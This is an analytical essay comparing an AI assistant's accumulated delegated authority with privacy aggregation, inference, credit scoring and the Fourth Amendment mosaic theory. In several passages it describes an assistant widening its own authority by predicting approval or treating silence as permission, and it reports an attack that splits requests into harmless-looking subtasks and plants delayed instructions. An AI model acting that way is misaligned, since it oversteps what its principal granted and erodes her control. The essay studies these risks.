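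Rating each task by itself makes good sense for tasks that are dangerous in themselves, but it works less well for the director. Sorting mail, scheduling and writing summaries are routine and mostly reversible. Payments are harder to reverse, but $200 is a small amount. Adding a supplier to a list may get the safest rating, because she can delete the entry in seconds. Yet that grant turns a right to pay known suppliers into a right to pay anyone. The danger comes from combining it with another grant, so rating the task by itself would not show it.

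Reputation could make matters worse. Under the proposal, agents that have earned little trust face tighter limits, including caps on the value of each transaction, while agents with good reputations work with little interference. Forty uneventful payments of $200 might therefore help an assistant qualify for larger ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, but an honest assistant whose principal happens to give it only easy work would also build the same misleading record.

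They also recognise that permissions can combine badly. They want organisations to write permission rules as code, so that software can check before deployment that the combined effect of many grants still meets the system's safety requirements. This is more promising than rating tasks, because a requirement can apply to an outcome regardless of which grants produce it. The director might require that no money go to a supplier that a person hasn't approved. That would rule out the combination of (d) and (e), and any future grants with the same combined effect. But she has to think of the requirement first, and a requirement that the assistant must not decide who gets a hearing would be hard to write.

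*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking each action individually, as it happens, cannot detect some violations without also raising false alarms.

### The comparison with database inference

Computer scientists met a version of Solove's problem in databases that publish only statistics. Suppose a charity's database reveals the total salary of any group of at least five people but never an individual's salary. Someone asks for the total for all ten staff and gets $500,000, then asks for the total for everyone except the director and gets $440,000. They now know that the director earns $60,000, although both queries were allowed.

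Surapani and colleagues compare this with agents that use several tools. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a list of contacts and an inbox may work out a relationship that none of them reveals on its own. They conclude that the analogy holds in principle, because permitted access can together produce knowledge that nobody authorised, but that it doesn't hold for the mechanism. Database researchers assumed a fixed set of data and statistical questions, so they could keep track of the questions or add random errors to the answers. Those defences don't transfer directly to an agent, which draws on many kinds of changing sources and combines them by reasoning in ordinary language. From a review of 89 sources, they identify the two main gaps in current designs as limits on aggregation and enforcement of rules at the moment an agent acts.

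Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, comes close to directly comparing AI authorisation with privacy aggregation. The paper links agents' combined access to the "mosaic effect", a term used in handling classified information for harmless pieces that together form a revealing picture. Tallam asks whether a person whose agent may read several sources may also see the result of combining them. Tallam wants systems to have rules about which combinations they allow, and considers the general problem unsolved. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, similarly finds that controls on single steps are least effective against disclosures that emerge from combining several responses.

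All three works are about what an agent or its user comes to know. The director's problem with (d) and (e) is what the assistant can do, and it would remain even if the assistant learned nothing she didn't already know. Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, argues that well-designed privacy law would do much to solve the privacy problems AI creates, but that claim is also about privacy. No published work seems to compare accumulated authority directly with aggregated data.

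Some evidence covers more than the combination of knowledge. Tallam reports an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks which together break a company's security policy. It succeeded 71 percent of the time across 14 business scenarios. Its methods included leaking data, widening the scope of a task, and planting instructions that would take effect later. The last two are closer to the misuse of combined authority, although a deliberate attack provides little evidence of how often ordinary grants of authority combine badly by accident.

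### Solove's premises, one by one

**Each grant, taken alone, is harmless.** This is roughly true of the director's grants. An assistant that could only edit a list of suppliers, or only summarise its own work, could do little damage. Grant (d) is a partial exception, because every payment puts up to $200 at risk. As with data, the harm depends largely on what else the other party holds. Approving suppliers, for example, is harmless only if the assistant can't pay them. The premise should therefore say that each grant would do little harm if it were the only one the system held.

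**Some set of grants allows something that no single grant allows.** This premise is more certain for (d) and (e) than it usually is for data. A company that combines a woman's records may draw a wrong conclusion about her health, but anyone who reads the terms of the two grants can see that together they let the assistant pay a stranger. The premise is less clearly true of gatekeeping, since sorting the mail already gives the assistant some power over who gets a hearing, and scheduling adds to it.

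The premise that the principal didn't expect the combination, and had no good reason to, needs the most change. A person whose data a company has merged usually can't see the file, but the director wrote the grants of authority herself and can read them whenever she likes. Any bookkeeper would also recognize the conflict between approving suppliers and paying them, so missing it would be at least a little careless.

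The principal has a better excuse if the assistant's powers change without her involvement. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, or that a tool's provider may change what it does. They want such changes to require new approval or tighter limits. Tallam describes a business system that was supposed to confine a user to one workspace. When that failed, the system silently continued with wider access that nobody had granted. A fairer version of the premise is that the principal couldn't reasonably have kept track of the combination. That would be true of many principals with dozens of grants, several people making them, or tools that keep changing.

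Expectation also matters for a different reason here. In Solove's argument, the person who disclosed the data is also the one harmed, and her surprise helps explain why combining the data wrongs her. The former employee whose letter went unread had granted the assistant no authority. Her complaint is just as strong, and perhaps stronger, if the director foresaw what would happen. The director's expectations bear more on how much blame she deserves than on whether anyone was harmed.

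**The combined authority harms or wrongs someone.** It clearly can when the assistant uses it. The charity loses $180 to the fraudster, and the trustees meet without hearing about the volunteers. Whether the authority harms anyone before the assistant uses it is an open question, as is whether the merged file harms anyone if nobody has read it, and neither example settles it.

Combining the right to pay suppliers with the right to approve them causes more harm than the sum of what each right would cause alone. The fraudster gets nothing from an assistant that has only one of the two rights, and $180 from an assistant that has both. With volume, the harm is just the sum of small losses. The $8,000 is exactly forty times $200, which makes it a case of what Citron and Solove call the aggregation of small harms. The two kinds of harm need different remedies. A monthly cap of $1,500 would limit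 how much the fraudster could take, but the assistant would still pay him until the director took back the right to approve suppliers.

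## Inference: what profiles reveal, and when a prediction becomes a decision

Inference means using data on a person and on others to derive a fact that the person hasn't disclosed, often only as a probability. Unlike aggregation, which combines a person's own records, inference may need very little data from her, because a company can rely on what it knows about other people. Suppose an online pharmacy knows which of its past customers had diabetes, and finds that 30 percent of those who bought both foot cream and unsweetened drinks had it. When a new customer buys both, the pharmacy can put her chance of diabetes at 30 percent, even though she has disclosed only those two purchases.

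Inference often accompanies aggregation. None of the ill woman's four records mentions her illness, so a company that combines them still has to know what such a pattern usually means. Inference can go wrong in a way that aggregation can't, because a conclusion drawn from true records can be false. If the pharmacy treats a 30 percent chance as a yes, it will be wrong about seven in ten of those customers.

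Authority might grow by a similar shortcut. An assistant that can predict what its principal would approve could stop asking her, and so decide matters she never delegated to it. How well it could do this depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which is a separate question from whether it is permitted to.

### What data brokers sell

Data brokers collect personal data from many sources and sell it, usually without dealing with the people it describes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined nine of them in *Data Brokers* (2014). One had about 3,000 segments for nearly every American consumer. A segment is a list of people who share a trait that the broker has either recorded or only inferred. Segment names included "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest". The FTC pointed out that a maker of sugar-free food could use the diabetes segment to send discounts, while an insurer could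 use it to classify people as higher risk.

To build an inferred segment, a broker can start with people whose trait it knows, perhaps from a survey, and look for how they differ from everyone else in its files. It then scores the others by how closely they resemble the known group and chooses a cut-off. A lower cut-off produces a longer list to sell, but with more mistakes.

American regulators have begun to object to inferences as well as to the data behind them. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics, a location-data company, had used people's movements to infer characteristics such as their medical decisions and religious views, and had sold those inferences. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

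Many segments describe the people in them poorly. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers. Compared with choosing internet users at random, buying a segment raised the share of people with the desired trait by between 0 and 77 percent on average. If one random user in five has the trait, a 77 percent increase brings the share to about 35 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the people on the list are there by mistake. An advertiser may not mind, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little, but a person whom an insurer wrongly takes for a diabetic has more to lose. The audit is seven years old, though, and brokers may have better methods now.

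### From Facebook likes to language-model agents

In the best-known experiment on inference, *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied more than 58,000 Facebook users who had volunteered their likes and personal details. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they condensed a table of about 55,000 likes into 100 components and used these to predict the users' characteristics. The reported accuracy was 85 percent for telling Democrats from Republicans and 88 percent for telling gay men from straight men, although few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay.

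The 88 percent means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that 88 percent of the men the model labels as gay are gay. A model of this quality could use a cut-off that correctly classifies roughly 80 percent of gay men and 80 percent of straight men. Among 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would then label 40 gay men and 190 straight men as gay, so only 17 percent of the men with that label would be gay.

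Other traits are harder to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of at most 0.43 between predicted and actual income when they used only likes and status updates. A correlation of 0.43 means that the predictions accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in income. For personality, a meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. Predictions of this quality can help a company choose among a million people, but they give little information about any one person.

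Language models remove the need to train a separate model for each trait, and an agent with a search tool can look for the evidence itself. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists. With its most accurate model, the agent returned about 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them correct, in 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human analysts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts per person, all correct.

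The agent found much of this by searching rather than inferring, since researchers publish their papers, employers and email addresses. Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because so much about them is public. In a second study, they recruited 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results and confirmed 92 percent of them. One volunteer's posts included location tags from cafés in one city on working days and from another city at weekends, along with reviews of expensive restaurants. The agent inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which any single source stated. The volunteer was shocked, and confirmed all of it. This is only one case, though, and the 92 percent figure includes both facts the agent looked up and facts it inferred.

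An assistant can also reveal sensitive facts about the person it works for. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models memories about ten fictional people, including records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, flights and dinners. A separate model, which saw only the message and the reply, tried to guess the sensitive fact. One reply asked a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes without naming it.

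When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but the recipient could still guess it in 16 to 25 percent. Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesses that the recipient would have got right without the sensitive records. However, they allowed it three guesses and counted a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away, so a single reply would probably leak less often. They also invented the people and their records, which is common in this field. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for testing what language models can infer, and *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) makes a similar complaint about tests of personality.

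### Can everything be inferred from everything?

Some privacy scholars have concluded from such experiments that the law should stop treating certain kinds of data as sensitive. If a model can infer a person's religion from her electricity use, a rule that protects only records of religion protects very little. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this conclusion privacy nihilism and argue that it rests on the unproven claim that AI can infer everything from everything.

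They object that developers often choose data because it is easy to get and then stretch a complicated idea to fit it, which they call conceptual overfitting. In one of their examples, a well-known study of depression and Instagram photographs, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy by their answers, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colours of their pictures. A doctor would treat the questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews, a medical history and physical examinations. At best, then, the model could predict from colours how these workers had answered a questionnaire, which falls well short of diagnosing depression.

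The problem gets worse when one inference rests on another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a project that used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then used the movement to infer what she was feeling. If each step were right 80 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64 percent of the time. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also doubt that an accuracy score can settle whether a model works. If a model gives someone an 80 percent probability of having a trait, she is classified as having it when the developer sets the cut-off at 79 percent, but not at 81.

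This is a good argument against "everything", but a weaker one against many particular inferences. A home address is easy to define, unlike depression or political orientation, and Chen and colleagues' volunteers could say whether the agent had got theirs right. The link between insulin and a fridge doesn't depend on an unexplained correlation either, since anyone who knows how people store insulin can follow it.

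An inference can also do harm because it is bad. For example, a lender could turn people down because a model treated the colours in their photographs as signs of depression, even though it could not detect depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference seriously strains laws that protect only listed types of data. They would keep the listed types but also regulate who receives the information and for what purpose.

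### Unreasonable inferences and other people's data

A person who objects to an inference often has a legal right to correct the facts behind it and little else. Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) call this the accuracy trap in *From Defense to Advocacy*. If a lender infers poor health from an accurate list of purchases, the customer has no error to correct. They argue that lawmakers designed the law mainly around the collection of data, but they don't claim that it ignores inference altogether.

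Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes a remedy for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify, when they are used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person the inference is about could challenge the result afterwards.

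The requirement of an acceptable basis matters most here, because it can rule out an accurate inference. The colours in someone's photographs might predict missed payments, and a regulator could still decide that lenders should not look at them. But someone has to make that judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about which bases are acceptable. The right would also not protect people from reasonable inferences they dislike. For example, a lender that infers from falling deposits that a borrower has lost her job has probably met all three requirements.

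Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy, set out in a 2021 article of that name, starts from the people whose data make a prediction possible. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using data from many others to predict sensitive information about her, against her will or without her knowledge, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. The pharmacy's new customer is in this position. Even if she keeps quiet about her health, other customers' disclosures have already made her foot cream a clue to it. Refusing to share her data would hardly change the pattern the pharmacy has learned.

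Friends can expose a person even more directly than strangers can. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites several studies that inferred sensitive attributes from people's social links and group memberships.

One could object that medicine depends on the same kind of reasoning. A doctor who suspects diabetes from a patient's thirst relies on what earlier patients reported, and few people think she should stop. Mühlhoff's conditions allow this, since the patient came to the doctor to find out what was wrong. The conditions are harder to apply when someone benefits from a prediction they never asked for, such as when a bank notices signs of fraud on a customer's account.

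### The SCHUFA case

A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to repay, on the assumption that she will behave as people with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked what information the agency held on her, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

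European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The German court that referred OQ's case to the Court of Justice of the European Union saw that SCHUFA's answer would leave a gap in this protection (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

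The Court closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. It relied on evidence that, in practice, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read the right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed.

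Under the ruling, the decision is made at the point where the outcome is in effect settled. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between real and formal authority. No lender had granted SCHUFA the power to refuse loans, but the agency acquired it because lenders stopped looking much further than the score. The charity director may come to rely on an assistant's recommendations in the same way. If she approves whatever it recommends, then on the Court's reasoning the recommendation is the decision. This is an inference from the case, which did not concern assistants.

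High agreement alone doesn't show that a bank relies on the score. The bank could agree with it in 98 percent of cases because its own staff examined the same debts and came to the same conclusions. A better test is whether the bank's decision would have changed if the score had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The director could apply this test to herself by asking whether she would have noticed if the assistant had recommended the opposite.

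The law in this case protected OQ, whom the score described, and not the lenders who used it. In most of the assistant's work, the director uses the predictions, as the lenders did, and they describe suppliers, volunteers and former employees, as the score described OQ. When the assistant predicts what the director herself wants, she is both the user and the person described.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

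In medicine, for example, when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly only 68 percent of the time.

Rid and Wendler (2014) therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, then use the answers to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues suggested using a language model trained on the patient's own writing instead.

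The case for such a tool is that it only has to do better than relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time. If it were right 80 percent of the time, refusing to consult it would mean giving more patients treatment they didn't want. In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Sharadin (2018) questions whether statistics about a group are the right sort of evidence for such a choice. Even if 80 percent of women her age would refuse a ventilator, she may have had her own reasons for wanting one. A tool trained on her letters and emails would partly meet this objection, but it would still have to predict how she would apply her views to a situation she may never have considered.

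A credit score predicts what a borrower will do, and somebody else then decides whether to lend to her. When a tool predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose, the prediction replaces a decision that was hers to make. Such a substitute is justified only because nobody can ask her. That justification would not extend to a patient who is awake, however accurate the tool was. Few people would accept a surgeon who didn't ask for a patient's consent because the software was 95 percent sure that she would say yes.

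A hospital could give the prediction to the relative as evidence and let the relative decide. That seems better, but the SCHUFA case is a reason to watch how it works in practice. If tired and frightened relatives nearly always follow the prediction, the hospital has let it determine the decision.

### Authority without a further grant

Each of the charity director's six grants names a task. Suppose she adds a seventh, (g), for the assistant to handle routine requests as she would. At first it knows little about her and asks about almost everything. A year later it has seen her approve 19 out of 20 claims for volunteers' travel and turn down every evening event, so it settles both kinds of request itself. It then starts to decline speaking invitations because most are in the evening. She has made no new grant, but the words "as she would" let it decide more kinds of request as it gets better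 at predicting her, or as it becomes more confident, perhaps too confident, that it can.

The other grants don't expand in this way. An assistant that is only allowed to draft replies would exceed its authority by sending one, even if the director would have approved the text. A prediction of the principal's approval can properly extend the assistant's authority only if the principal has agreed that such predictions will count as permission. In practice, though, the director might notice that the assistant had sent a reply, think it a good one and say nothing. The assistant could then take her silence as permission to send the next.

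*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes research in which information about a user shapes how an agent interprets requests, makes plans and acts. One small example comes from Huang and colleagues' study, in which an assistant inferred a need and asked a hotel for a fridge. Nobody had told it to ask, and it could have completed its task without doing so. Huang and colleagues treat this as a leak of information, but the assistant also made a minor decision for the user.

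Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) provide the nearest evidence on silence in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They ran 80 conversations between an assistant and each of 300 simulated users. When the assistant could consult its memory, 38 percent of its responses carried forward something about the user from an earlier conversation, often by taking it for granted. The users mostly did not object. The summaries then included values that the assistant had introduced and nobody had corrected, despite instructions to record only what the user had said. When the researchers removed these remarks by the assistant, the number of personal attributes it newly inferred over ten conversations fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000.

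Refusing to answer didn't help the users much either. Among simulated users told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those who had it, and a refusal pushed the next prediction towards "not covered". Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the pilot had only eight people. When users could speak freely, few of the values the assistant carried forward were wrong. The experiment also concerned facts about users, not decisions on their behalf. But if an assistant handled wishes the same way, one unchallenged guess about what the director wants could become a settled instruction.

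Mühlhoff's point applies in part to AI assistants. A company could train an assistant on the approvals of thousands of managers, and it would then predict a new user's wishes from other people's decisions on her first day. The pharmacy's customer can't stop the pharmacy from guessing, but this user can let the assistant guess freely and still require it to ask before acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) allows for such a rule by separating the right to infer from the right to act, and by distinguishing between predictions, recommendations, decisions and their execution.

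A defender of the assistant can reply that accurate predictions serve the principal, and that asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. If the director gets 200 routine requests a month and each takes her a minute, she spends more than three hours on them. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time would make ten mistakes and save her that time. If the mistakes do little harm and she can reverse them, she might sensibly accept them to save the time, and it would be odd to call that a loss of control.

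The reply works well for travel claims, but it leaves out that the ten mistakes are unlikely to be random. A 95 percent average doesn't show where they fall or how much they matter. They will tend to come where a request is unusual or the director has changed her mind, and some of those requests will matter far more than the other 190.

It also assumes that the assistant is predicting the right thing. The assistant has a record of what the director approved, and she may have approved many things because she was busy. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's complaint about convenient data applies here by analogy, since an assistant could treat whatever she let through as what she wants. Once it starts declining evening events for her, the record stops improving, because she no longer sees invitations she might have accepted, and a new interest in public speaking would never show up.

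She could deal with some of this by deciding one request in ten herself before seeing what the assistant would have done, then comparing the two. That would take her about twenty minutes a month and give the assistant fresh evidence. Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirements could also guide her, although they wrote them for companies that profile the public. For example, past travel claims are a relevant basis for judging the next travel claim but a poor one for deciding whether to answer a complaint.

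Even a perfect prediction may not be an adequate substitute for her judgement if other people are entitled to that judgement. The trustees employ her to think about the charity's affairs, and she might have changed her mind about the former employee's letter on a second reading. If they ask why nobody replied, it probably won't be enough for her to say that the assistant correctly predicted she would have ignored it.

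## Is there a point at which the total becomes too much? The mosaic theory in American law

A principal who worries about the total authority she has granted might set a limit on it. American judges have argued for sixteen years over whether to set such a limit on police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence. Watching a car on a public road isn't a search, so an officer needs no warrant to do it. According to the mosaic theory, enough of this watching can amount to a search even though no single part of it does. *A Shattered Looking Glass* defines the theory as a claim to privacy in certain quantities of information, whether or not people have any privacy in the individual pieces.

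### From a month of driving to a week of phone records

The theory entered the law through a drug case. Police attached a GPS device to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, and tracked it for 28 days. They had a warrant, but they installed the device a day after the warrant expired and outside the district it covered. The device reported the car's position every seven seconds while it was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this prolonged tracking was a search, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

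*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) sets out Judge Douglas Ginsburg's two reasons. A stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil". The journeys together also revealed things that none of them revealed alone. In Ginsburg's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but it reveals much more if she goes to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later. He cited the Supreme Court's decision on FBI rap sheets as a precedent.

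Judge Sentelle disagreed. He put a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway at zero and added, as quoted in Lawfare, that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". The arithmetic is correct, but Sentelle assumed that the harm of the whole is the sum of the harms of its parts, which Ginsburg had denied.

A better objection is that Ginsburg's example doesn't support a time limit on tracking. Two journeys reveal the woman's secret, while a month of someone else's commuting might reveal almost nothing. He described a compositional harm, but a time limit treats it as threshold accumulation. Duration is a reasonable proxy because the longer police track someone, the more likely they are to record a revealing combination, but a time limit would not cover the woman's two journeys.

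When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that a search had taken place. The majority relied on the police's trespass on the car, so it didn't need the mosaic theory. Five justices showed sympathy for the theory in separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that society didn't expect police to follow every movement of a car for so long. He declined to say where the limit lay, because the police had "surely" crossed it before four weeks were up. Justice Sotomayor was more concerned with the government's power, and asked whether people expect it to combine records of their movements to learn about their religion or sex lives "more or less at will".

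In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to phones. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of which masts a suspect's phone had used. The records located him about 101 times a day, though only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be. Tokson (2020) reports in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* that lower courts then divided over the mosaic theory.

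### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr, the law professor who gave the theory its name, thinks courts should reject it. He accepts its aim of stopping new technology from giving police much more power than they used to have, but he doubts that judges could apply the theory.

His most obvious objection concerns how long tracking must last to count as a search. If 28 days is long enough, what about 14 days, or 3.6? If a device switched on for only one hour a day, a court would have to decide whether four weeks of tracking counted as 28 days or 28 hours. Police might also track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for another three a few years later. Under a seven-day limit, a court would have to decide whether to add the two periods together.

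Courts would also have to decide which sources count together. Kerr imagines police who follow a suspect for six days by GPS, three days through phone records and one day by eye. A court could count that as ten days of surveillance or six. State and federal investigators might each track the same man for five days, and neither would reach the limit alone.

Officers also need to know in advance what they may do. Suppose tracking becomes a search after seven days, and on the second day police learn that the suspect has committed a crime. If they continue for ten days, a court might later treat the whole period as one search and exclude the evidence from day two. The officer on day two can't tell whether she is conducting a search, because that depends on what she and perhaps other agencies do next.

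Kerr would have judges choose between two simpler rules. They could hold that a method of surveillance is never a search and leave its regulation to legislatures, or hold that it is always a search.

Some supporters of the theory gave rather thin replies. One group of scholars wrote that settling such questions "is why we have judges". Solove and other privacy scholars signed a brief in *Jones* pointing out that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in Fourth Amendment law. But an officer on day two of surveillance still wouldn't know whether it required a warrant.

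Christopher Slobogin's reply is better. He proposed a statute with different requirements for different lengths of surveillance, such as twenty minutes or 48 hours. A legislature can choose a number without claiming that the exact figure is special, as it does when it sets a speed limit. The statute would tell officers how long is too long, but it would still have to specify which sources count together.

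Others used data to look for the limit. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a paper that applied machine learning to the questions of whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and at what point a mosaic forms. Such research could show how much more a computer can infer from a week of movements than from a day. But if the inferences improve gradually, someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

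### Chatrie and the two hours

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Virginia after apparently talking on a mobile phone outside. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google's Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google gave police anonymous records of the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside that radius. They then obtained the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

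On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result, but because he considered the records Chatrie's property. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant.

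The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote that the Court had never treated Fourth Amendment protection as starting only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the 1967 case that established the modern test for a search, police had recorded only 18 minutes of phone calls.

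The Court also raised objections much like Kerr's, but treated them as reasons to protect any amount of location data. Kagan asked, if the limit were six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would separate state and federal investigations double the allowance?

Kagan's most original argument is that police were selecting the two hours from "an all-encompassing database" of everywhere each user had been. They could wait until they knew when the crime had happened and then ask for exactly the hours they needed. She regarded this ability to choose as a benefit to the government rather than a limit on its power.

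The government also argued that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily, since Location History was an optional service that only about a third of account holders had turned on. The Court replied that Google prompted users repeatedly, warned some of them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and didn't say in the prompt how often it would record their location. It also rejected testing each app and feature separately. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to turn something on, so under the government's test they would lose protection by using their phones in ordinary ways.

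Justice Alito dissented. He thought the Court shouldn't have taken the case, because its opinion wouldn't change the outcome for Chatrie. He also relied on older rulings that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records a business makes when they use its services. *Carpenter* had made an exception, but he saw three reasons not to extend it: users chose to turn Location History on, the request centred on a public place, and the data covered only two hours. He had written in *Jones* that four weeks was surely too long, and he now wrote that two hours was "surely" too short to produce an all-encompassing record. These positions are consistent, because a person can recognise clear cases on both sides of a line without knowing exactly where it is.

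Alito added that the majority had replaced one line-drawing problem with another. It would now have to explain why phone locations are protected and bank records aren't, even though bank records can show which doctors a person pays and which churches she supports. He also asked about Amazon purchases and Google searches, and the majority didn't say how it would treat them.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those acting for it, not private companies acting on their own. The decision therefore limits what police can take from Google's records but didn't prevent Google from compiling them. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025, before the ruling, but many other apps still collect locations. The UNC School of Government gives the Starbucks app as an example.

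### Has the mosaic theory ended?

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. If obtaining two hours of data already counts as a search, courts have little reason to ask whether two days is too much.

This seems right for phone locations. A defendant no longer has to show that police collected a large amount of location data, which was the theory's main use in such cases. The Court in effect chose one of Kerr's two simple rules, that the method is always a search. Kerr had filed a brief on the government's side (*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, 2026), and he called the opinion "surprising" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

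The claim is less convincing for other kinds of surveillance. The Court distinguished its 1983 ruling on public roads but didn't overrule it, and that ruling suggests that a camera doesn't conduct a search when it photographs a number plate at one junction. If 200 cameras photographed a driver over six months, he would still need something like the mosaic theory to object. He would have a harder time than before because the government could quote the Court's remark about intrusions that go "too far". Lopez (2026) warns in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that without legislation *Chatrie* may turn out to be a high point for digital privacy.

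In *Chatrie* itself, Kagan protected two hours of data partly because the database as a whole could expose a person's life. Aggregation, the idea behind the theory, therefore still helps explain why this kind of data deserves protection, even though judges no longer have to count the hours.

After these cases, lawmakers can either limit the total, as *Carpenter* seemed to do with its seven days, or protect a whole kind of data regardless of the amount. None of these judges or scholars considered decision authority, so applying either strategy to the charity director's assistant is an inference from their reasoning.

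### A limit on the director's grants

Suppose the director decides that her assistant may hold no more than 20 grants. A twenty-first, such as permission to order stationery, would be useful and looks no more dangerous than the twentieth, so she makes an exception, and the same reasoning will justify a twenty-second.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Likewise, the director is still in charge after one minor grant of authority, and one more never seems to change that. Yet she clearly wouldn't be in charge if she had handed over every decision.

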